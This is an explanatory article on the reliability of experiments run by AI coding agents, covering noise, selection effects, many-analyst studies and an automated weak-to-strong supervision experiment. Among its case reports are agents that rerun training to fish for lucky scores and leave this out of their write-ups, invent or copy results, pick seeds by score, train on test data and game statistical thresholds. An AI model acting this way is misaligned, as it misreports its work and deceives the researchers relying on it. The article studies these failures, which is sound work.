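# Experiments run by multiple AI coding agents, and how far their findings can be trusted

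## How coding agents run experiments, and why the same task can give different answers

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, see the output and continue without a person at each step. Since 2025, researchers have given such agents whole experiments to run. The agent chooses a design, writes and runs the program, and reports the numerical results, often while many copies of the same model do the same work in parallel. How far the report can be trusted depends on a series of earlier choices that readers rarely see.

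The AI Village is a project that gives several commercial models a computer each, internet access and a shared chat. In an early case in 2025, its staff asked the agents to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Tekofsky recounts in *Research Robots* that the agents, working for 30 hours over two weeks, recruited 39 people for a study of how trustworthy humans find recommendations from an AI. But they left out the experimental condition, the treatment that some participants get and others do not, so they had no groups to compare and the answers could not support any conclusion.

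Agents have improved since then. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's own estimate that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Their judgment lags behind, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which reports that when the evaluation nonprofit METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

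### One experiment, step by step

Suppose we give an agent a program that trains a small image classifier and ask it to find out whether a new training recipe improves the classifier. A person could do this in an afternoon.

Problems can start with how an agent interprets the question. "Better" might mean more accurate, or equally accurate after less training, and the agent has to choose one meaning before it writes any code. It can also choose a question that it has no means of answering. The AI Village's first design called for 90 experimental conditions and 126 participants. The project's staff stepped in because the plan included payments and confidentiality that the agents could not provide. While scaling the plan down, the agents merged the recruitment form with the experiment and lost the condition.

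The agent next chooses a measure, the number it will report as the answer. It might use the share of all test images that the classifier labels correctly, or the same share for only the category it handles worst, and a new recipe can raise one while lowering the other. *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) gives a clear example from stock-market data. Agents had to determine whether daily trading volume in a large US index fund had changed over ten years. Those that measured volume in dollars found growth of about 6 percent a year, and those that measured it in shares found a decline of almost 5 percent. Both results are arithmetically correct, because the price of a share rose over the decade. But someone who reads only that volume grew cannot tell that a different measure would have given the opposite answer.

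The agent then writes the code, making dozens of smaller decisions such as how to resize the images, which damaged files to drop, and how long to train. At this stage it can introduce ordinary bugs. It can also misuse held-out data, which are reserved for testing the result, and this mistake is harder to see. If test images get into the training set, or if the agent checks the test score each time it adjusts the recipe, the final score overstates how well the classifier will do on new images.

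Each training run involves chance, because it starts from random internal values and goes through the images in random order. A single number, the random seed, determines both, and changing it alone changes the accuracy somewhat. An agent that trains the classifier only once with each recipe therefore can't tell how much of the difference in accuracy comes from the recipes and how much from chance.

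The agent then has to interpret the results. If the old recipe scores 91.0 percent and the new one 91.6 on 1,000 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points (the square root of 0.91 × 0.09 / 1,000). That is roughly how much a score would typically shift with a different set of images, and variation between seeds adds to it. A gain of 0.6 points is therefore weak evidence, but it is in the hoped-for direction, so an agent can easily report it as an improvement. In a cruder misreading from the AI Village, Claude Opus 4.1 tried to compute sample statistics from three pilot responses, which came from the agents testing the form, and concluded that the sample was "biased" because all the participants were young and preferred not to state a gender.

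If the gain looks too small, the agent may try something else, and it has to decide when to stop. These choices can make the usual significance test unreliable. The test calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if the recipe made no difference, and researchers commonly accept a finding when the p-value is below 5 percent. P-hacking means varying the analysis, or adding data, until the p-value falls below that threshold, and then reporting only the version that did. With twenty independent tries at a recipe that does nothing, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. An agent can run twenty analyses with very little effort, while a person would need days.

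This can all happen without anyone intending it. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites theoretical work on how an analyst who repeatedly returns to the same dataset can reach conclusions that fit its chance patterns, even though no single step looks unsound. When the instruction is to raise a score, an agent may also engage in reward hacking at this stage, which means raising the score in a way that does not achieve what the score was meant to measure.

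Last, the agent writes the report, which may not match the artifacts (the code, logs and result files that the run leaves behind). The report may contain a number that no computation produced (fabrication), or present a real number as the result of a different experiment, metric or run (misattribution). In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents wrote confident reports on wholly invented results. Others reproduced the published findings of a well-known study from their training data without analysing the file they had.

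An analysis path is the full set of choices (measure, sample, controls, model) that leads from data to an estimate. Two copies of one agent can take different paths from identical instructions because a language model draws each fragment of text at random from a probability distribution. A copy whose first plan happens to contain the words "dollar volume" bases the rest of its analysis on dollars. Gao and Xiao gave every agent the same instructions and data, and they attribute the variation between runs solely to this random sampling. Fixing the random seed in the classifier's training code would not remove the variation, because the seed only makes the finished program repeatable and does not affect which program the agent chooses to write.

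The harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and limits, also affects the results. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.4, in three harnesses on the same reanalysis tasks. It did best in OpenCode, where it also generated far more text and code, cost more and took longer.

### Several agents on one question

A run is one complete attempt, from first instruction to final report, and it costs little. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the median agent took 53 minutes and cost $3.17 to get from raw data to its first report. It therefore makes sense to start many runs, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers using coding agents all day, often in concurrent sessions. If the agents agree, the strength of that evidence depends on how much of each other's work they could see.

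In the simplest arrangement, every copy works alone. Gao and Xiao put each agent in a sealed container with read-only access to the data, because in a trial run without containers, agents could open each other's reports on the shared disk. Isolation lets a researcher treat the runs as separate attempts, so a wide spread of answers shows how much the result depends on how the data are analyzed. A narrow spread is harder to interpret, because copies of one model have the same training and may all make the same mistake.

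Other projects let the copies communicate, through a forum where they post findings or a leaderboard that ranks their scores. Useful ideas then reach every copy quickly and fewer copies waste time on dead ends, but errors spread in the same way. In the AI Village, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept failing to press buttons on its screen and blamed software bugs. Its complaints led another model, o3, to start a bug list. During the human-subjects experiment, o3 spent most of its time expanding that list to 26 entries, and GPT-5 spent almost the whole period helping. Tekofsky describes the bugs as fictional. Three models had worked from the same false premise, so counting how many agreed would have made it look well supported. A leaderboard adds another problem, because every copy can see the score it has to beat and can keep trying against the same test.

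Researchers also commonly have some agents review the work of others. In Gao and Xiao's design, two AI reviewers rated each report from 0 to 10 on every hypothesis and wrote comments, after which the original agent revised its work. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor, a separate model that judged whether each run was valid. It read the whole transcript, including the code and its intermediate output, and could compare the numbers in a report with those the code had printed. This access matters a lot because a reviewer who sees only the report can judge whether the method sounds reasonable but can't tell an invented coefficient from a computed one.

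### What it means to repeat a result

Researchers use "replication" loosely for several operations that catch different errors. Re-running the original code on the original data shows whether the code produces the reported number. This exposes a fabricated figure but not a bug, because the bug runs again too. Re-running with a new random seed also shows how much of the result was luck in training. In a re-implementation, someone who has not seen the code writes new code from the description of the method and runs it on the same data. A bug in the original then tends to show up as a mismatch in the results, as does a description too vague to follow. Only repeating the study on new data can show that a finding was an accident of the original sample.

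Kohler and colleagues, who draw these distinctions, tested how well agents re-implement. They took 48 social-science papers whose results human checkers had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted each paper's description of its methods and blanked out the numbers in the results tables. An agent then had to write new code to fill in the blanks. The blanking was necessary because, in early versions of the set-up, agents that could see the published results often copied them.

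For the three best agents, the new coefficients had the same sign as the originals more than 85 percent of the time and fell within the 95 percent confidence interval more than 70 percent of the time. Kohler and colleagues traced most of the mismatches to papers that did not specify their methods fully, and fewer to mistakes by the agents. All 48 papers had passed the re-running test, so code existed that produced the published numbers, but the written description was sometimes not enough for anyone else to reproduce them.

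### Human analysts diverge too

Incomplete descriptions are one part of an older problem. Competent people often reach different answers to the same question, even when they start from the same data. Many-analyst studies measure how much the answers differ by having independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) asked 61 analysts in 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The data covered 2,053 players and 3,147 referees. Twenty teams found a statistically significant bias and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, where 1 means no difference and 2 means dark-skinned players had twice the odds of a red card. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables.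 The analysts' expertise, their prior opinions and their ratings of each other's work did not readily explain the differences in results.

Some of the spread comes from the question's wording. *One data set, many analysts* points out that the question doesn't specify which population of players it concerns, whether to adjust for league, position or the referee's experience, or where to draw the line between dark and light skin.

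Researchers in a larger study tried to explain why results diverged, and largely failed. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, using survey data from 31 countries. Every team that finished became a co-author whatever it found, which removed the usual incentive to produce a striking result. Sixteen teams drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions. Of these, 54 rejected the hypothesis and 23 supported it; in the other 12, teams judged that the data could not test it. Some teams had to change their results after the organisers tried to reproduce them and found coding mistakes, or code that did not match the model the team had intended.

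The organisers then catalogued 166 decisions across 1,261 statistical models, no two of which were identical. The decisions common enough to analyse explained 2.6 percent of the variance in the numerical results, the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2 percent, and about 95 percent remained unexplained.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses under one name. The organisers had supplied two measures of immigration and six of policy support, on matters as different as jobs, pensions and housing. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in social science, in which a researcher has a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. The reply defends the design but doesn't really remove the objection. If Engzell is right,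 some of the apparent disagreement arose because the teams were answering different questions, and a coding agent given a loosely worded instruction is in much the same position as those teams.

In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test six hypotheses on 17 years of trading in a European stock-index future, which they estimated took about 27 person-years. They introduced the term "nonstandard error" for how far an estimate moves with another analyst, whereas a standard error expresses how far it would move with another sample. They measure the nonstandard error as the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, the distance between the 25th and the 75th percentile.

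For the hypothesis that market efficiency had not changed over time, the median estimate was a decline of 1.1 percent a year. The nonstandard error, which is the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, was 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error that the teams reported was 2.5 points. In a normal distribution, that corresponds to an interquartile range of about 3.4 points, so sampling error alone would produce about half the observed spread. Menkveld and colleagues think no single analysis path is the right one, so they do not treat the spread as a collection of mistakes. But it was smaller among papers that reviewers rated highly and among papers whose results were easier to reproduce, and rounds of peer feedback reduced it. Participants underestimated the spread.

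When different analysts reanalyse ordinary published work, they usually find an effect in the same direction as the original study, but often of a different size. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) used a random sample of 100 published studies, stratified to cover the field, which avoids favouring questions that analysts are likely to disagree about. At least five independent analysts reanalysed each study. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74 percent reached the original conclusion, 24 percent found no effect or an inconclusive one, and 2 percent found the opposite. Only 34 percent of the new effect sizes were within 0.05 of the original on Cohen's d, which measures effects in standard deviations. Every reanalysis supported the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments, compared with less than a third of the observational studies.

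Copies of one model reach different results even though they don't differ in training, habits or incentives, as human teams do. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents built on two models. The interquartile range of the agents' estimates went from 0.4 percentage points a year for the quoted bid-ask spread, which the instructions defined, to 10.7 for trading volume, which the instructions did not define.

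## Agents that take random variation for an improvement

Gao and Xiao's agents reached different answers because they made different analysis choices. Chance differences between training runs can also mislead an agent, even when its method stays the same. The risk is greatest when the task is to raise a score. The agent changes the program, runs it, keeps the change if the score went up, and tries again, often hundreds of times.

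### How much the best of many results owes to chance

Suppose again that the image classifier has an average accuracy of 91.0 percent, and that its score varies across random seeds with a standard deviation *s* of 0.4 points. An agent tries ten changes to the recipe that have no effect, trains the classifier once with each, and keeps the best result. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the best of the ten scores will on average be 1.54*s*, or 0.6 points, above the true value. The agent reports 91.6 percent, but the improvement comes entirely from picking the highest score.

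The factor 1.54 comes from the distribution of the largest of *n* draws. If Φ(x) is the probability that a single score falls below x, measured in standard deviations from the mean, then the probability that all *n* scores fall below x is Φ(x)ⁿ. Its derivative, nφ(x)Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹, is the density of the largest score, where φ is the normal density. The mean of the largest score is the expected lead.

| Identical configurations tried | Expected lead of the best over the average | With *s* = 0.4 points |
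|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 0.6 points |
| 20 | 1.87*s* | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51*s* | 1.0 points |

An agent that tracks its best result so far will also see what looks like steady progress. If it runs identical configurations, the second result has a one-in-two chance of being the best so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Over 100 tries, that produces about four new records on average after the first result (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2).

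Usually some of the changes do have an effect, so part of the winner's lead is real. If the candidates' true scores vary with standard deviation *t* and the noise has standard deviation *s*, the real share of the lead is on average t²/(t² + s²). When *t* is half of *s*, that share is one fifth.

The simplest remedy is to run the winner again with new seeds and report only the new results, which played no part in choosing it. Averaging several seeds for every candidate also helps, but it takes more compute, because the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, about agents that speed up the training of an image classifier, reports each solution's score over 200 runs, which cuts the noise about fourteenfold compared with a single run.

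Retesting often shrinks a result without eliminating it. In *A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models*, Moloshnikov, Kunitsyn and colleagues (2026) had language models tune physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy a differential equation. One model proposed a change to how the network transforms its inputs and outputs, a second wrote the code, and a third logged the result for the next round. On one problem, the error was the amount by which the solution failed to preserve quantities that the equation conserves. This error fell about 325-fold in the selected run and more than 100-fold on average over repeated random initialisations. The gain in the selected run may therefore have been up to about three times the typical gain, though both were very large.

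A drop on retesting can have more than one cause. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes two automated search methods, neither of them a coding agent, that looked for better reward signals for a learning program. CMA-ES concentrates its search around candidates that have scored well, and the other method picks candidates at random. Each candidate first got a score from three seeds per task. The researchers then re-evaluated the three finalists from each method on ten fresh seeds per task. The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell, by 0.10 to 0.18, and the best of them went from 0.707 to 0.587. This is consistent with selecting candidates on noisy scores. But the scores of all three random-search finalists rose, by 0.02 to 0.11, which selection does not predict. The new seeds may have differed from the old ones in difficulty.

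### Claimed improvements in the logs of agents

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest check on how agents read their own results. It compares what agents wrote with what their experiments returned, using the logs of 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. A language model picked out passages in each log where the agent stated a belief, a prediction or a verdict on a result. Ordinary code then discarded any quotation that did not appear word for word in the log.

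Most of the logs, 91 of them, came from PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours to improve a small language model. Another 20 came from Chip-Bench, where agents optimise a hardware design that a hidden grader scores. The other eight came from the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible. Only the Chip-Bench and speedrun logs included the real results of individual experiments, so Shi and colleagues could check the agents' verdicts on 150 Chip-Bench experiments and 310 speedrun experiments.

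An experiment counted as a true improvement if its logged result beat the best earlier result in the same run. By this standard, 16 percent of the experiments that agents read as improvements in the speedrun were true improvements, as were 29 percent of those in Chip-Bench.

| The agent's verdict | Beat the run's best: speedrun | Beat the run's best: Chip-Bench | A later experiment built on it: speedrun | A later experiment built on it: Chip-Bench |
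|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

In the speedrun, the agents' verdicts were still informative, since a claimed improvement was sixteen times as likely to be real as a result the agent had rejected. But the agents claimed far too many improvements, which Shi and colleagues attribute to noise, because running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most changes to the configuration did. Later experiments built on 91 percent of the claimed improvements, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments (60 percent) built on one that was not real.

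In Chip-Bench, by contrast, experiments that the agent called improvements beat the run's best no more often than those it did not comment on, so its verdicts carried almost no information. Agents also made little use of these verdicts in deciding what to do next, and built on rejected results slightly more often than on claimed improvements. Noise may not be the main reason for the misjudgments, because the grader is hidden and an agent's own tests can measure something different from what the grader measures.

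Shi and colleagues count a claimed improvement as true only if the result set a new record for the run. A result that beat the starting point or the previous attempt therefore counts as a false improvement if an earlier result was better. They did not rerun any experiments, so a configuration that set a new record by luck counts as a true improvement, and even a series of identical configurations produces a few such records. The 16 percent figure is therefore based on new records in the log, and the share of changes that would help again on a new seed could be higher or lower.

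### Agents that allowed for the noise

The company Prime Intellect, which Shi and colleagues cite for their speedrun logs, ran the contest on a larger scale. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (2026) covers 153 runs by agents built on 18 models. The agents had to get a language model of 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few training steps as possible. (The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on, so lower is better.)

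To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight seeds that it could not change and reach an average loss below 3.27859, which is 0.00141 below the threshold of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin so that a recipe with a true average of exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand times. This implies that the loss of a single run varies with a standard deviation of roughly 0.0013. The luckiest of ten single runs of an unchanged recipe would then be about 0.0020 below the recipe's average, which is more than the margin. Under the eight-seed rule, such a run could not become a record by itself, but it could still lead the agent to pursue the wrong experiments. Prime Intellect introduced restrictions of this kind after models in earlier runs manipulated the number of samples to pass the statistical test.

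The agents differed greatly in how they dealt with noise. Their instructions gave an estimate of it that was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself instead. In 42 runs the agent also found that the loss changes a little even when the same recipe runs twice on the same seed, because graphics processors do not repeat a calculation exactly. The instructions had left this out on purpose. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, and an agent that knows this can detect a smaller difference between two recipes with the same amount of compute by comparing them on a shared seed.

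The runs in which agents measured the noise tended to rank near the top of the results. Prime Intellect also found that the stronger models tested borderline results on three seeds instead of one, and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. After combining several changes, these models tested each one again and removed those that no longer helped. Kimi K3, for example, deleted two mechanisms that had led to its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. This does not prove that measuring the noise caused the better results, since the stronger models also differed in other ways.

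Weaker models often made the opposite mistake and gave up on good ideas too early. They rejected a whole family of methods after testing one seed, or discarded small gains that could have added up. Some treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique, row normalization, because of its own scaling bugs. Noise in a single run can hide a real improvement as easily as it can produce a false one, and nobody notices when an agent discards a real improvement.

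Agents can also correct for the selection effect once they have seen it in their own results. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, gave four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 a raw language model with 4 billion parameters and 104 hours to improve it. The agents could request unlimited evaluations on six tasks, and they requested 255, covering 174 versions of the model. They noticed that the best single score tended to be too high, and from the second day on they evaluated 23 of their best candidates again. For 19 of the 23, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, which would happen by chance about three times in a thousand. The average excess was 0.4 points and the largest was 1.1.

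That bias was tiny compared with the total gain, from 16.1 to 66.1 points, but it mattered in the final stage. The last step in the recipe raised the score from 65.5 to 66.1, and a single evaluation could easily have shown a 0.6-point gain by chance. Zhou and colleagues reported the final model's average over three evaluations rather than the campaign's highest single score, 66.9. They also tested the model on a second set of tasks that the agents did not know about. The score there rose from 8.7 to 46.7, so most of the improvement cannot have come from selecting lucky scores.

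These repeats removed luck in the scoring but not in the training, because the agents re-evaluated the same finished model without retraining it. That is enough for someone who wants to use the model, since a model that did well because of a lucky seed is still good. But finding out whether the training recipe works requires training a new model from the start.

### Agents that reran experiments to get a better score

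In some cases the agents knew they were selecting noise. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each, without internet access, to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

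When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only briefly in its final write-up, and only for some of the measures. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A reader of either report would have seen a detailed description of a new mechanism and a higher score, with no reason to suspect that the mechanism had little to do with the score.

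After Epoch AI's staff excluded the improvements that came from rerunning, Fable 5 had no gain left, because its technique did not improve performance. Sol's method still had a small gain. On a generous reading, it achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it also made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent when they counted only the part of the method that the task allowed and compared scores after similar training times. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from existing methods that Sol had copied.

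Owen and Bye call the behaviour likely reward hacking, but they leave open whether the agents were cheating deliberately, confused, or acting incoherently. The inflated score looks the same to the reader of a report in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Telling an agent how large the noise is may help if it has underestimated it, but an agent that already knows can use the same information to decide how often to rerun.

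Shi and colleagues found the same practice in the PostTrainBench logs, and their rules count choosing a seed by its score as reward hacking. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 rarely broke the rules, but in three of their four violations they ran one recipe with several seeds and kept the best result. Other models mostly broke the rules in a different way. Of the 24 violations by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, 22 involved writing training data based on the test questions. Repeating the runs with new seeds would expose seed selection but not this use of the test questions, because a model trained on such data will do well on the test every time.

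### How many runs it takes to compare two agents

The same arithmetic applies when people compare two agents, models or recipes to see which is better. Suppose repeated runs of each vary with a standard deviation σ and the true difference between the two averages is δ. With *n* runs of each, the measured difference has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, δ has to be about 2.8 times that standard error, which gives *n* ≈ 16(σ/δ)². Detecting a difference as large as σ takes about 16 runs of each, and detecting one half that size takes about 63.

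The rule matches figures published by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent configurations ten times each, at two settings of randomness, on a benchmark of 500 software problems. They found standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points and calculated that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point about 36. With σ at 1.5 points, the rule gives exactly 9 and 36.

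In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) measured the variation on a single task in much more depth. In each run, an agent received a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and could run up to 40 experiments to improve it. One million flights that no agent saw served as held-out data. The score was the AUC, the probability that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, and the starting program scored 0.7148. In the main part of the study, they paired three agent harnesses, such as OpenCode, with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times.

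Repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings using three runs each, a common number in published comparisons of agents, the weaker one came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. They estimate that distinguishing the agents would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

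Replacing one model with a larger one from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091. With 52 runs per pairing, that difference was 7.1 standard errors from zero, so it was clearly real. But someone who ran each model only once would have picked the smaller one 28 percent of the time.

Almost none of this variation came from retraining. In the runs that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka checked, retraining a finished program changed its score by only about 0.0002. The runs differed because the agents had written different programs, and possibly because the hosted models changed slightly between runs. The comparison therefore needed more complete runs. Retraining each finished program with more seeds would have cost far less, but it would not have made the comparison any more reliable.

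Random variation also affects Prime Intellect's own ranking of models. After 24 hours, two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically about 54 training steps apart, while the best runs of Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 were only 35 steps apart. Because multi-day runs are expensive, Prime Intellect usually started at least three per model and continued the most promising one, so the published results are the best of several attempts. The large gaps in the ranking probably reflect real differences between the models, but the order of models with similar results is uncertain.

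Choosing the best of several attempts makes sense when the aim is a good program rather than a fair comparison. In the flight study, the best of three attempts had a median score 0.0081 higher than a single attempt, close to the 0.009 expected from perfect selection (0.85 × 0.0107). The gain was real because the programs truly differed in quality and the selection used one set of flights and the final score another.

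The selection worked only after Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka removed the runs that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, trained on the labelled evaluation data or calculated features from the flights they were supposed to predict. Without them, the top score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. The flights used for selection and scoring all came from 2006, and on flights from 2007 the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting code.

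## Nine parallel agents on one alignment problem

In April 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an experiment that, like the flight study, raises the question of whether agents' improvements carry over to new data. Nine copies of Claude worked in parallel on a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, and came close to the maximum score. The researchers then tried some of the agents' methods on other tasks and on a commercial model, and the results were much more uneven.

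### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model supervises a larger one. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and nobody can yet test how well that would work. Researchers therefore use the small model as a stand-in for the human and the larger model as a stand-in for the more capable AI.

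Burns and colleagues devised this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), and later work such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three steps. Researchers first train the small model on correct answers, which makes it the weak teacher. They then train the large model, the student, on the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones. Finally, they train another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find its ceiling, the performance it can reach with good supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

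PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right on 60 percent of the test questions, the ceiling is 80 percent, and the student reaches 70 percent, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A student that copies its teacher scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its teacher scores below 0.

Because the PGR is a ratio, a narrow gap magnifies small differences. One point of accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05 when the gap is 20 points, but by 0.2 when it is 5 points. The PGR also depends only on the student's final answers, so a student that finds the right answers without learning from the teacher gets the same PGR as one that did learn from it.

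### What the agents had and what they achieved

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, both from the openly available Qwen family. Models of this size take less than two hours to train, so agents could try many ideas. The researchers prepared three datasets, each for a task with two possible answers: judging which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, or whether a program is correct. Each dataset had one test set similar to the training data and one out-of-distribution test set, drawn from other sources or made up of harder problems.

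To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data. Their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked on the same chat data. Each had its own sandbox, an isolated workspace for writing and running code. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code for the others to reuse. The researchers removed the correct labels from the sandboxes, so agents had to send their predictions to a remote scoring service, which returned a PGR. They could submit as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions reduced gaming only when the cap was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours, because under looser caps the agents rationed their attempts.

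The agents also had no fixed workflow. In earlier trials, the researchers had required them to propose, plan, code and test in that order, and the agents did worse. The fixed order led them to start full training runs before checking with a small test whether the underlying assumption was true.

The agents reached a best PGR of 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work. Computing and model fees cost about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent time.

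The comparison with the two researchers is uneven because they tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The researchers also spent less time on the problem. If they worked eight-hour days, they spent 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The unlimited scoring matters more for how far to trust the result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it turned their test set into a validation set, which the agents used to choose between methods. Lucky scores probably don't account for most of the rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but the methods may have suited those particular questions. Only a test on other data could show how much of the gain was general.

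### Different starting points and shared ideas

Each of the nine agents began with a different and deliberately vague suggestion. One was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to give some training examples more weight than others. Wen and colleagues ran a second team of nine without suggestions. That team improved more slowly and had a lower final result, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that this result was still almost three times the human baseline.

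To see why, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven families, then measured how widely each team's agents were spread across them at each moment using Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of agents working in family *i*. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.2 bits, and nine in the same family give 0. The directed team stayed spread out, while the undirected team quickly concentrated on a few families, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

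Copies of one model given the same instructions are likely to think of the same things first. A shared forum can strengthen this tendency, because an agent that reads about another's high score has a reason to try something similar. A team that covers more kinds of methods is more likely to try one that works well.

More detailed guidance did not help. In development runs, agents that worked from a large pool of specific ideas Claude had written in advance made much less progress. Many of the ideas were again forms of self-training, and others sounded principled but failed in practice.

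Agents that cannot see each other's work also tend to stay with their early ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight separate runs of one agent on the same programming problem. The runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and the gaps remained after much more computing. When a language model compared the submitted programs by approach, they fell into five clusters, and each run mostly stayed in the cluster where it had settled.

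The agent's conversation history seems to be part of the cause. In tests on 11 tasks, Cai and colleagues periodically cleared that history but kept the files, which raised the average score from 0.45 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they also started four fresh copies each time and continued with the best, the score was 0.71.

This narrowing is hard to see from the code. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed agents through 500 rounds of changes to programs that train or prompt language models. The edits looked as varied at the end as at the start, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. By round 300, the agents' gains on the score they were optimising were 2.0 to 2.6 times their gains on separate tests. Some of that difference may be ordinary loss in transfer, because the separate tests covered related tasks rather than the same one.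 The paper shows that the two trends occurred together, but not whether narrower ideas caused the poorer transfer.

A follow-up to the April experiment casts doubt on the value of different starting points. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) ran 21 teams of five agents that tried to make a small model resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea for all five agents, and seven received a different idea for each agent.

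The different ideas made the early search broader, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea, but this advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the value when ten of eleven methods belong to one family. The teams without human ideas finished highest, but their lead was within the uncertainty.

Both results can be right. The April suggestions were vague, while the later ones were complete proposals that agents could abandon. Every follow-up team also began with a shared survey of the literature. But the April comparison had only one team of each kind, so the benefit of different starting points is less certain than the size of the difference suggests.

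### From chat data to other tasks and a commercial model

Wen and colleagues took two of the methods the agents had found on chat data and applied them to mathematics and code. They allowed changes to numerical settings but not to the methods' components. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse than the weak teacher's.

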